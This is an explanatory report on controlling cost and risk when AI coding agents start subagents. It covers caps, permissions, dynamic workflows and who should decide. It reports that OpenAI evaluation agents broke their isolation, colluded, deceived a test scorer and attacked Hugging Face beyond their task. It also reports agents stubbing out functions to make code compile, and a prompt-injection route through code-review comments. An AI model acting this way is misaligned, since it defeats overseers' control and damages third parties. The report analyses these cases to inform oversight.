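An operator can reduce the price of each subagent by choosing its model. In Claude Code, the variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL names a model, and CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE makes that model override any model chosen by the lead agent or specified in a subagent's definition. The setting also covers workflow agents and members of agent teams. Anthropic lists some subagents that keep their parent's model even when the override is on.

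OpenAI's Codex has a weaker version, in which the operator sets a default model for subagents. The lead can override the default by naming a model when it starts a subagent, and a custom agent's file can override it too. The default saves money when nothing overrides it, but it isn't a hard limit because the lead can choose a more expensive model.

Claude Code also lets operators ban particular models, and the effect depends on the method. If a list of allowed models excludes the one set for a subagent, the harness usually runs the subagent on a permitted model instead and, in an interactive session, shows the user a warning that names both models. Since June 2026, operators have also been able to block the request itself with a permission rule such as Agent(model:opus). That rule matches what the lead writes in its tool call, so it probably misses a subagent whose definition already names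 Opus.

If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much, the 400 subagents in the earlier example cost about $21 an hour instead of $103. The lead can still start as many subagents, and it may start more if the cheaper model returns poor reports.

### Spend caps

A spend cap is the only limit in the table that directly bounds what a run costs. In applications built on the Claude Code loop, there is no cap unless the programmer sets one, using the option `max_budget_usd` in Python or `maxBudgetUsd` in TypeScript. The harness estimates the cost of all requests made by the lead and by its subagents at every layer.

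When the estimate reaches the cap, the harness does three things:

1. It refuses to start more subagents and returns the message "Budget limit reached".
2. It stops the subagents that are still running in the background.
3. It ends the run with a result that identifies the budget as the reason.

The final cost can be somewhat above the cap. Anthropic tells programmers who set a $5 cap to expect a final cost "at or above" $5. This is probably because the harness receives the cost of a request only when the request finishes, and several may be running at once. In the worked example, a late request costs about 6 cents at Fable 5.2's prices if the model writes 1,000 tokens, so twenty running at once could add about $1.20.

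The concurrency cap affects how quickly a run spends its budget. Anthropic's sample configuration for auditing every service in a codebase turns nesting off and allows five subagents at once and $5 in total. With the subagents from the earlier example, the run would reach $5 after about 12 minutes, or after about three minutes if 20 ran at once. The total cost is roughly the same, but the slower run gives a person more time to notice a problem and has fewer requests under way when it stops.

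The cap limits spending only within a single call to the harness. A program that makes ten calls, each with a $5 cap, can spend $50 or slightly more. A firm that wants to limit spending across many runs has to set the limit at a higher level. Some firms route their developers' requests through Anthropic's Claude apps gateway, where an administrator can set spending limits for individuals. Since the end of October 2026, Anthropic has also offered shared monthly budgets for groups of developers.

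Subscribers have a usage limit that covers the main conversation and its subagents together, which bounds their total use in each period. But since August 2026, Claude Code has by default continued a session automatically when the limit resets, so an unattended session with too many subagents could stop for a few hours and then start using the next period's allowance.

Neither OpenAI's guide to Codex subagents nor OpenClaw's page on nested subagents lists a spend setting, so operators of either product may have to rely on a limit that the model provider enforces on the account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, links token budgets to a June version of the Codex command-line program, so Codex may offer a limit on use outside its subagent settings. Vaughan also describes a mode in which Codex can start subagents unasked, and says that the thread and depth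 caps still apply in it.

### Task budgets and other advisory limits

A spend cap can waste work because it ends the run regardless of what the agents have finished. Suppose a run reaches its $5 cap when four of five security reviewers have reported. The harness stops the fifth and ends the run, so the lead may never combine the four reports into an answer, in which case the user has paid $5 for findings that exist only in the session record.

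Anthropic's task budgets give a model a target for how many tokens to use on a job, so it can plan its work to finish within that target. The target isn't enforced, so a model that misjudges the job or starts more subagents than it needs can exceed it.

Claude Code's size setting for dynamic workflows is also advisory. Anthropic added it in July 2026 and described it as a guideline and "not an enforced cap". Since 24 July, the default has been to aim for fewer than 15 agents, but a workflow could still start 40.

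The two kinds of budget work well together if the target is lower than the cap. For example, an operator might set a task budget equivalent to about $4 and a spend cap of $5. A model that keeps to its target then has time to write up its results, and the harness stops any model that reaches the cap.

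## Can hard limits stand in for a model's own restraint?

Restraint in delegation has three parts: not starting too many subagents, starting them only where they help, and briefing and supervising them well. Hard limits can largely replace the first. They have little effect on the second, because the harness counts subagents but doesn't check whether the task needed them. The third depends on permissions and on someone reviewing the work.

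| Limit | Too many subagents | Subagents that don't help | Poor briefs and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Stops further layers | No effect within the allowed layers | No effect |
| Concurrency | Limits how many run at once | Only when they exceed the cap | No effect |
| Spend | Ends the run at a set cost | Only once the waste reaches the cap | No effect |
| Allowed types | No effect | Blocks the types that the operator left out | Fixes each type's tools and standing instructions |
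| Permissions | No effect | No effect | Restrict what a badly briefed subagent can do |

### The cap-setting dilemma

Suppose a model starts four needless subagents on every small task, such as finding where the code calls the login function, and each subagent makes the same four tool calls the lead could have made. With the token counts from the earlier worked example and Fable 5.2's prices, the input tokens for this search cost about 14 cents if the lead works alone and about 65 cents with the four subagents.

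No limit stops this. Only four subagents are running, and Claude Code's default cap is 20 at once. None of the four starts a subagent of its own, so the depth limit has no effect, and spending is far below a $5 cap. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a day would pay about $5,200 a day for the extra input.

The operator can lower the cap, but that also affects large jobs. The right-hand column below covers a search that divides into ten independent six-minute parts, assuming the lead starts a new subagent whenever a place becomes free.

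| Cap on subagents at once | Login search | Search with ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Four subagents, 65 cents | Ten at once, 6 minutes |
| 4 | Four subagents, 65 cents | Three rounds, 18 minutes |
| 2 | Two subagents, 37 cents | Five rounds, 30 minutes |
| Agent tool removed | No subagents, 14 cents | One agent, 60 minutes |

A cap of two subagents makes the large search five times slower, and the model still starts two needless subagents on every small task. Only removing the subagent tool stops the waste completely.

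The large search may go worse than the table suggests, because the error message at the cap includes an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the setting. In an unattended run, nobody is there to raise it. A lead agent that starts two subagents and does the other eight parts itself needs 48 minutes, and everything it reads accumulates in its own context window.

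This loss barely changes the bill. If the large search takes 60 tool calls, input costs about $1.83 with one agent and $1.90 with ten subagents, because Fable 5.2's cached tokens are cheap. The operator loses time, and perhaps quality, since Opus 5 completed fewer of Smyth and colleagues' file reviews without subagents. An operator who adjusts the cap by watching costs will see the savings on small tasks but not the faults that a large review missed, and will probably set the cap too low.

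The right setting depends on the mix of tasks. If an operator runs 100 login searches for every large search, removing the tool saves about $52 per large search. Removing it is worthwhile only if the slower, possibly less complete large search costs the operator less than $52.

Anthropic briefly limited Claude Code to 200 subagents per session, a limit that Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (2026) describes as a protection against runaway delegation loops. A model that started four needless subagents per task would have reached the limit after 50 tasks, and the harness would then have refused useful subagents too.

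Operators can reduce the problem by setting different limits for different jobs. In applications built on the Claude Code loop, the programmer sets the limits for each call to the harness. An application that answers short questions can leave out the Agent tool, while one that audits whole codebases can allow ten subagents. This works when the programmer knows the size of a job in advance, but a developer using a general programming agent may ask for a login search and a full audit in the same session.

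Restricting which types of subagent the lead can start is another partial solution. A lead limited to security reviewers can't start a general-purpose subagent for the login search, but it can still start a reviewer for a two-line change that doesn't need one.

Limits also cannot increase delegation, only reduce it. MiniMax M3 mostly worked alone in Ding and colleagues' office tasks, and no cap, however high, would have made it delegate more.

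### Briefs, permissions and review

The harness doesn't stop a vague brief from reaching a subagent, but it can limit what the subagent does with it. A reviewer that has only tools for reading and searching can't damage the code, even if it completely misunderstands its job. The limit has to cover every tool that can change files, though. Anthropic points out that a reviewer without editing tools can still change files if it can run shell commands.

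Subagents also inherit permissions, sometimes against the operator's intention. An operator can give a subagent its own permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. But Claude Code ignores that mode when the main conversation runs in auto mode or in either of two modes that approve actions without asking. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each tool call may go ahead. Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless a user or organisation had chosen another default. So for many operators, setting a stricter mode for a reviewer subagent will have no effect. Rules that deny a particular action are more dependable because they apply to both the main conversation and its subagents.

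Permissions can also spread from a subagent to the lead agent. When a background subagent needs approval, the request appears in the user's main session. If the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant covers every agent in that session, including the lead. A user who approves a command for one carefully limited subagent may not intend to approve it for the others.

In auto mode, the classifier also reviews a finished subagent's work and report before the lead receives them. It presumably checks for forbidden or dangerous actions, so it would probably pass a subagent's security review that missed half the faults. The lead or a person still has to judge the quality of the work.

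That is hard to do at scale, as an investigation published in August 2026 shows. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agent runs at OpenAI, most of them very long, often millions of tokens each. The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They had only six days on site, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large nested trees of subagents.

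These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. The researchers tried to check the work by hand, but the reports were long and hard to interpret, so they had to rely substantially on the agents. The researchers expect they missed other errors.

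Delegating was probably right, since the researchers say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI help. A lower cap on subagents would have reduced the amount of analysis without making the rest more reliable. Better prompts improved the results somewhat. The researchers also had to ask OpenAI to raise a hard limit on tokens per minute, which went from 40 million to 400 million over the three visits.

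### The Hugging Face incident

The agents under investigation had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI itself had launched them on 8 July, when it started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The large number of agents was therefore not the result of a model starting too many.

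OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a software repository they could all access, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they began working together to deceive the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the scoring worked.

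The agents assigned each other a lot of work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate at about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents doing the work were already running, even though the pattern looks like delegation through several layers.

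A limit on starting subagents would not have prevented these assignments, because it applies when an agent requests a new subagent from the harness, and the coordinator could recruit agents that OpenAI had already launched. Limits on each agent's resources didn't contain the group either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board handed its accumulated work to a better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran down. The project could then continue on the successor's budget.

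Effective isolation would have addressed the problem more directly. OpenAI could also have run fewer agents in a shared environment, which would have left fewer to recruit, but that would have limited OpenAI's own launches rather than the model's delegation.

The incident doesn't show that limits on subagents fail to restrict them, since Wijk and colleagues do not report that any agent exceeded such a limit. The figures also don't measure how readily the models start subagents. The circumstances were unusual, too. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and for the evaluation OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

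The incident is more informative about the third part of restraint. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

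Developers can limit how agents communicate as well as how many run. In June 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that messages from a user's other sessions no longer carry the user's authority, and a session refuses permission requests that another session relays. Anthropic also limits how many messages a session in the Claude desktop app's Code tab can send to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. In November, it raised that limit from 10 to 20.

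### When a limit isn't in force

A limit helps only if it exists and works in the version the operator runs. The July 2026 release notes announcing the new depth and concurrency settings, reposted as *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, also list a fix for the spend cap, which had not been stopping background subagents. An operator who set a $5 cap in June could have spent considerably more.

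Since June, Anthropic has let administrators block such older versions by setting a minimum version below which Claude Code will not start.

Upgrading can also remove protection. Operators who relied on the limit of 200 subagents per session lost it when they installed the new version in August. An operator who read on 21 July that nesting was off by default and left the setting alone had three layers of subagents three days later. Setting the nesting depth explicitly in the configuration would have prevented this. Many operators may never have looked at these settings, including the spend cap, which is off by default.

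A setting can also fail without any obvious sign. Claude Code ignores unrecognised fields in a subagent's definition, so a misspelled maxTurns leaves the subagent without a turn limit and produces no error message. Newer versions record the likely misspelling in a debug log, which the operator has to turn on and read.

Operators' own checks can fail in a similar way. A project's subagent definition may include a hook that inspects each command before it runs. Until the user marks the folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hook but still runs the subagent. On macOS and Linux, a hook script that isn't marked as executable fails without blocking the command. Since November, programmers who write such checks into their own applications have been able to make a failed check block the action.

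Some gaps are in the harness itself. Until mid-June 2026, auto mode did not review a subagent before it started, and Anthropic acknowledged that a subagent could therefore request a blocked action without review. The fix shows that the developer maintains the limits, but an operator who read the documentation before the fix could have expected more protection than the software provided.

Claude Code's concurrency cap applies to each session separately, so 50 developers who each run one session at the default cap of 20 can have 1,000 subagents running at once.

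A short test can catch many of these problems. The operator sets the concurrency cap to one, asks for a job with three parallel subagents and checks that the session record shows a refusal. Similar tests work for depth and spending limits, and they are worth repeating after each upgrade.

### Evidence of runaway costs

Anthropic's release notes are the most direct evidence that runaway delegation is a practical concern. Anthropic introduced the cap of 20 "so one message can't fan out unbounded background agents", according to the *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217* notes. The five-level depth limit in June and the limit of 200 in July had similar purposes. Adding three limits in six weeks suggests that Anthropic took the problem seriously. But the notes don't report bills or the number of affected sessions, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic was responding to frequent failures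 or guarding against rare ones.

A large bill alone wouldn't show that a model had delegated too much. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents and subagents used about $400,000 in credits over their six days of analysis, which OpenAI provided for free. The researchers chose to spend that much and considered the analysis impossible without it.

High token use can also come from too little delegation, as in the 2,000-file codebase where Opus kept opening files itself.

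To show that delegation caused a runaway cost, a user would have to publish the bill, the session record, the software version and the limits in force. The session record would show how many subagents ran and whether they did useful work. Users of Claude Code in VS Code have a quicker check, because since June it has shown how much of their recent usage came from subagents.

### Bounding the worst case

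The main purpose of a hard limit is to bound the worst case, such as an agent that keeps starting subagents over a weekend while nobody is watching. A limit can do this even if it is a poor way to decide which subagents should run. The available limits differ widely in how well they bound the worst case. The table applies the earlier estimate for Fable 5.2, about $103 an hour with 20 subagents running, to a single 60-hour run.

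| Limits in force | Approximate input cost over 60 hours |
|---|---|
| 20 subagents at once, no spend cap | $6,200 |
| 5 subagents at once, no spend cap | $1,500 |
| 20 subagents at once, $5 spend cap | A little over $5 |

Only the last figure is a real bound, because the first two assume subagents of ordinary size and larger ones could cost more per hour. Concurrency and depth limits only slow the growth in spending, which gives the operator time to intervene. A working spend cap is enough to prevent an unaffordable bill, whether or not the model shows restraint.

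Limits on the number or cost of subagents don't prevent every kind of loss. A single subagent with permission to delete a database can do so on its first turn, while well within those limits. Restricted permissions and isolation limit that kind of damage, and they are just as necessary for a lead agent that works alone.

Hard limits can also cap the worst case but leave the average cost high. The firm whose model starts four needless subagents on each of 10,000 small tasks loses about $5,200 a day, about twice the $2,500 cost of one session that keeps 20 subagents running all day. The small losses never trigger a limit because no single task costs more than 65 cents. A budget for the whole firm would cap the total, but once the money ran out, it would stop useful work along with the waste.

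## Should the model, the operator or the user make the choice?

Hard limits bound the worst case, but someone still has to choose within them. In principle, delegation is worthwhile when

V × Δp + w × Δt > Δc

Here V is the value of a correct result, Δp is the increase in the chance of getting one, w is the value of a minute, Δt is the number of minutes saved, and Δc is the extra cost. In the invented security review from the discussion of training, three subagents raised the chance of success by 15 percentage points and cost $3 more. If a correct review is worth $10, that increase is worth $1.50, which is less than the extra cost, so working directly is better. If the subagents also save 20 minutes and each minute is worth 10 cents, the total gain rises to $3.50 and delegating is better.

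No single party has all five quantities. The model has read the code, so it can best estimate Δp and Δt. The user knows what a minute is worth, and the operator usually pays the bill.

### The case for the model

Anthropic makes the case for letting the model choose most openly. In its general prompting guide, it advises developers to "let Claude orchestrate naturally" because its latest models delegate appropriately without explicit instruction. The best argument for this is that the lead agent learns about the task as it works, and someone writing a rule beforehand can't know what the agent will find. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to its product for office work, adds that a step-by-step prompt can confine the model to the steps the prompt's writer thought of.

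Fixed rules also become outdated as models change. Anthropic reports that in one of its own agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled up, so engineers made the harness clear the window. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the clearing became useless.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One deleted rule was to write no comments in code by default. The rule was wrong for some complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code.

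This is good evidence that many old rules had stopped helping, but weaker evidence about delegation, because Anthropic's statement covers scores on its own coding tests and not cost or the number of subagents. In Claude Code's standard prompt, Anthropic also tells Opus 5 not to start subagents unless asked, rather than leaving delegation to the model's judgement. For developers with their own harness, Anthropic recommends either explicit guidance on when Opus 5 should delegate or enforced caps. This advice supports letting the model choose within limits.

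Results from the office tasks of Ding and colleagues offer some independent support. Judged against the annotators' labels, six of the eight models made fewer errors than they would have by always or never delegating. The other two did slightly worse than always delegating.

### The case for the operator

The operator pays for the subagents, answers to customers for the result, and has to keep the service running when the model changes. Suppose a firm sells security reviews at a fixed price, and each subagent uses about 26 cents of input at Fable 5.2's prices, as in the earlier cost example. If the model starts three reviewers before an upgrade and twelve after it, their input cost rises from about 77 cents to $3.08 per review. If the firm's own code always starts three, an upgrade can't change the number of reviewers.

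Anthropic accepts this argument for some work. It recommends a fixed sequence of requests when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular procedure. In the Cowork guide, it tells users to write out the steps when the process matters, for example when a metric must be calculated the same way every time. OpenAI's programming interface divides the choice between the developer, who enables a feature called Multi-agent, and the model, which can then start and coordinate subagents itself.

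The operator also has the clearest interest in keeping costs down. The companies that train these models sell tokens, so they earn more when a model delegates more. There is no evidence here that Anthropic or OpenAI trained a model to delegate for that reason, and Anthropic's instructions to Opus 5 reduce Anthropic's own sales. But an operator can't inspect the training, so it has reason to keep control of its spending.

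The strongest objection to letting the operator choose is that the operator has to decide before seeing the task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) argues that workflows written in advance are usually more generic because they have to cover every edge case. This is a good objection to operators choosing the number of subagents for varied work. It is weaker against a spend cap, which the operator can set without foreseeing how the model will do the job.

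An operator's control can also be incomplete. Claude Code's ultracode setting lets the model decide when to launch a large group of subagents and removes the normal cap on how many can run at once. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, an administrator can turn off dynamic workflows for an organisation but can't block ultracode alone. If the organisation keeps dynamic workflows, its users can turn ultracode on.

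### The case for the user

In the earlier ten-part search, ten subagents cost about 7 cents more than a single agent and finished 54 minutes sooner. That is well worth the extra money if the user is waiting for the answer, but the time saved has no value if they won't read it until the next morning. The model has no information about which case applies unless the user provides it.

Several products leave the choice to the user. OpenAI's earlier Codex guide required an explicit request for subagents, and ChatGPT Work still requires one at most settings. Claude Code also requires one for Opus 5 under its standard prompt. Claude Code's built-in research command, which starts many subagents to search the web, runs only when the user invokes it.

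A rule of this kind depends on the harness being able to tell whether a request really came from the user. In Claude Code, the word "ultracode" in a prompt asks for a large group of subagents. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.210 the word also worked in a code review comment that another program passed into the conversation. A stranger who wrote such a comment could have started subagents at the user's expense. The word now works only when a person types it.

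The main objection to leaving the choice to users is that they have to know that subagents exist and when they help. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Opus 5 did much better when the prompt required subagents than when it didn't mention them, so a user who only asks for a thorough review may get a poor one.

Leaving the choice to the user suits individual subscribers better than employees working on a firm's account. Subagents use up a subscriber's own allowance, whereas an employee benefits from the faster answer while the firm pays any increase in the bill.

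A user can also opt in once for a whole session, through Ultra in ChatGPT Work or ultracode in Claude Code, and let the model decide which tasks need subagents. This spares the user from judging each task, but Anthropic warns that with ultracode on, each request uses more tokens and takes longer than the same request without a workflow.

### Dynamic workflows

Ultracode uses dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released as a research preview in the last week of May 2026 (*Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026*, 2026). In ordinary delegation, the lead agent decides after each turn what to start next. In a workflow, the model first writes a short JavaScript program that specifies which subagents to start, in what order and under what conditions. The harness then runs the program. Results pass from one stage to the next inside the program, and only the final answer enters the lead's context window.

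Anthropic gives several reasons for moving the plan into code. A model that works for long in one context window may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may also lose track of the original goal or rate its own findings too highly. A program that loops over all 50 items starts a subagent for each one, though a subagent can still review its item badly.

The user can inspect the plan before it runs. In a terminal, Claude Code lists the planned phases and offers to show the full script. Whether it does this depends on the permission mode:

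| Type of session | Does Claude Code ask before starting a workflow? |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits only | Every time, unless the user has waived it for a named workflow in that project |
| Auto mode | At the first launch only, and not at all with ultracode on |
| All permission checks bypassed | No |
| Unattended runs and applications built on the development kit | No, but permission rules can still block the launch |

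Auto mode is now the default on most individual and team plans, so many users will see the question once, and their later workflows will start without it.

The script also doesn't always show how large the job is. In Anthropic's sample, one subagent lists the files in a folder, and the script then starts another for each file. A reader can check the method but can't tell whether the run will use 41 subagents or 401. Anthropic suggests trying the workflow on a single folder first. A cap of 1,000 subagents per run limits the damage from a bad script, but at 26 cents each, the input for that many would still cost about $256.

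The user can watch the run and stop it but can't give it new instructions partway through. A user who wants to approve each stage has to run each one as a separate workflow. If the user edits the script and relaunches it, Claude Code reuses finished results only up to the first subagent whose prompt has changed, then reruns that subagent and all later ones. Changing a sentence that appears in every prompt therefore means redoing the whole run.

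### The Bun port

The best-documented large example is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did this in 11 days in May 2026 with about 50 dynamic workflows and, for much of the work, a pre-release version of Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

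At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* mentions hundreds of agents in parallel. The agents produced more than a million lines of changes. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but adds that his team would never have done the job by hand. The difference between the engineers' salaries and the $165,000 is therefore not money that anyone saved.

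The account is less of an argument for letting the model choose than it first appears, because Sumner made most of the decisions about the division of work:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Convert everything at once, keeping the structure of the old code | Sumner |
| Use one agent to write each part and at least two to look for faults | Sumner |
| Split the work into four groups of 16 agents | Sumner |
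| Write and revise the workflow scripts | Claude, at Sumner's request |
| Merge the new code | Sumner, after every test had passed |

Before any agent wrote code, he spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses this preparation. He then tested the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

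The first full run still went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid such commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

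Written rules solved those two problems, but they weren't enough for tests that wrote gigabytes of data to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Those tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", as Sumner puts it, so his team had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processor use. Even then, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The result seems to have held up. Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in his own copy. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after) and says his team has fixed them all.

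Several conditions made it reasonable to run so many agents. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that didn't depend on the old language. Merging the code was a separate step from releasing it, so the team could still back out. The person in charge knew the code thoroughly and watched the work for most of the 11 days. A user without that knowledge or that test suite could approve the same plan but would be much less likely to notice a failure.

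### Whose instructions count, and whose money it is

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how their models should treat instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the constitution, the parties whose instructions deserve weight are called principals, and they are Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should trust an operator roughly as an employee trusts a manager. An AI agent that merely takes part in a conversation isn't a principal, and neither is a tool that returns a result.

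In delegation, this means that the lead agent should treat a subagent's report as information, not as orders. The lead writes its subagents' briefs, so it acts towards them much as an operator or user would, but it shouldn't be able to pass on authority it doesn't have. If the operator has forbidden changes to a live database, the lead can't permit them in a brief. Claude Code follows the same idea in auto mode. When a workflow script writes a subagent's prompt, the classifier that reviews the subagent's actions doesn't treat that prompt as a request from the user.

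OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A developer's instruction normally outranks a user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent has to fill in details that its instructions leave open, while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The number of subagents is often one of those details. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce harm from mistakes, including staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

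These principles support a duty to be careful with other people's money, though they don't specify how many subagents to use for a job. A model should keep to a stated budget. If nobody has stated one, it should have a reason to expect that each subagent will help, and it should mention an unusually large expense before spending the money. If a user asks for 50 subagents and the operator's prompt includes an instruction to keep costs low, the model should normally follow the operator's instruction.

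A model should spend in proportion to what its principals want, and it can judge that only if they tell it something about cost and urgency. Spending too little can also waste money, as when an operator pays for a security review that misses half the faults.

An operator also can't rely on the duty alone. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and not every published training method teaches a model to economise. The reward for Kimi K2.5, for example, had no separate term for cost.

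### Which decider suits which job

Nobody seems to have tested the model, the operator and the user as decision-makers on the same jobs, so the recommendations in the table rest on the arguments above and on indirect evidence.

| Job | Best-supported choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of similar small requests | The operator decides in fixed code or removes the Agent tool | Little variety, and small amounts of waste add up |
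| Varied work with modest costs and changes that are easy to undo | The model decides under a spend cap | No single rule fits every task |
| One very large job | The user approves a plan after a trial on a small part | A mistake in the plan is expensive |
| Work with a deadline | The user asks for subagents or turns on a mode that allows them | Only the user knows what the time is worth |
| A procedure that must be the same every time | The operator or user saves a script | Consistency matters more than adapting to the task |
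| Deleting data, sending messages or moving money | A person approves the action itself | It may be impossible to undo |

Anthropic recommends reversibility as a criterion for deciding which actions need a user's confirmation. This criterion is more relevant to what an agent may do than to how many agents there are. For example, a lead agent could reasonably start ten read-only subagents without asking and still need permission to delete one file.

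High stakes can justify both more subagents and tighter control. If a missed security fault would be very expensive, for example, independent reviewer subagents may be worth paying for, but the operator has more reason to specify how they work and to have a person check the result.

Task variety is the easiest condition for an operator to quantify. In the earlier mix of 100 login searches for every large search, needlessly delegating every login search wasted about $52 per large search. If the model delegates only 10% of the login searches and always correctly delegates the large one, it wastes about $5.20. Letting the model choose is then better than removing the Agent tool if finishing the large search 54 minutes sooner is worth more than that. The operator can estimate the actual rate by counting how many login searches were delegated in a sample of session records.
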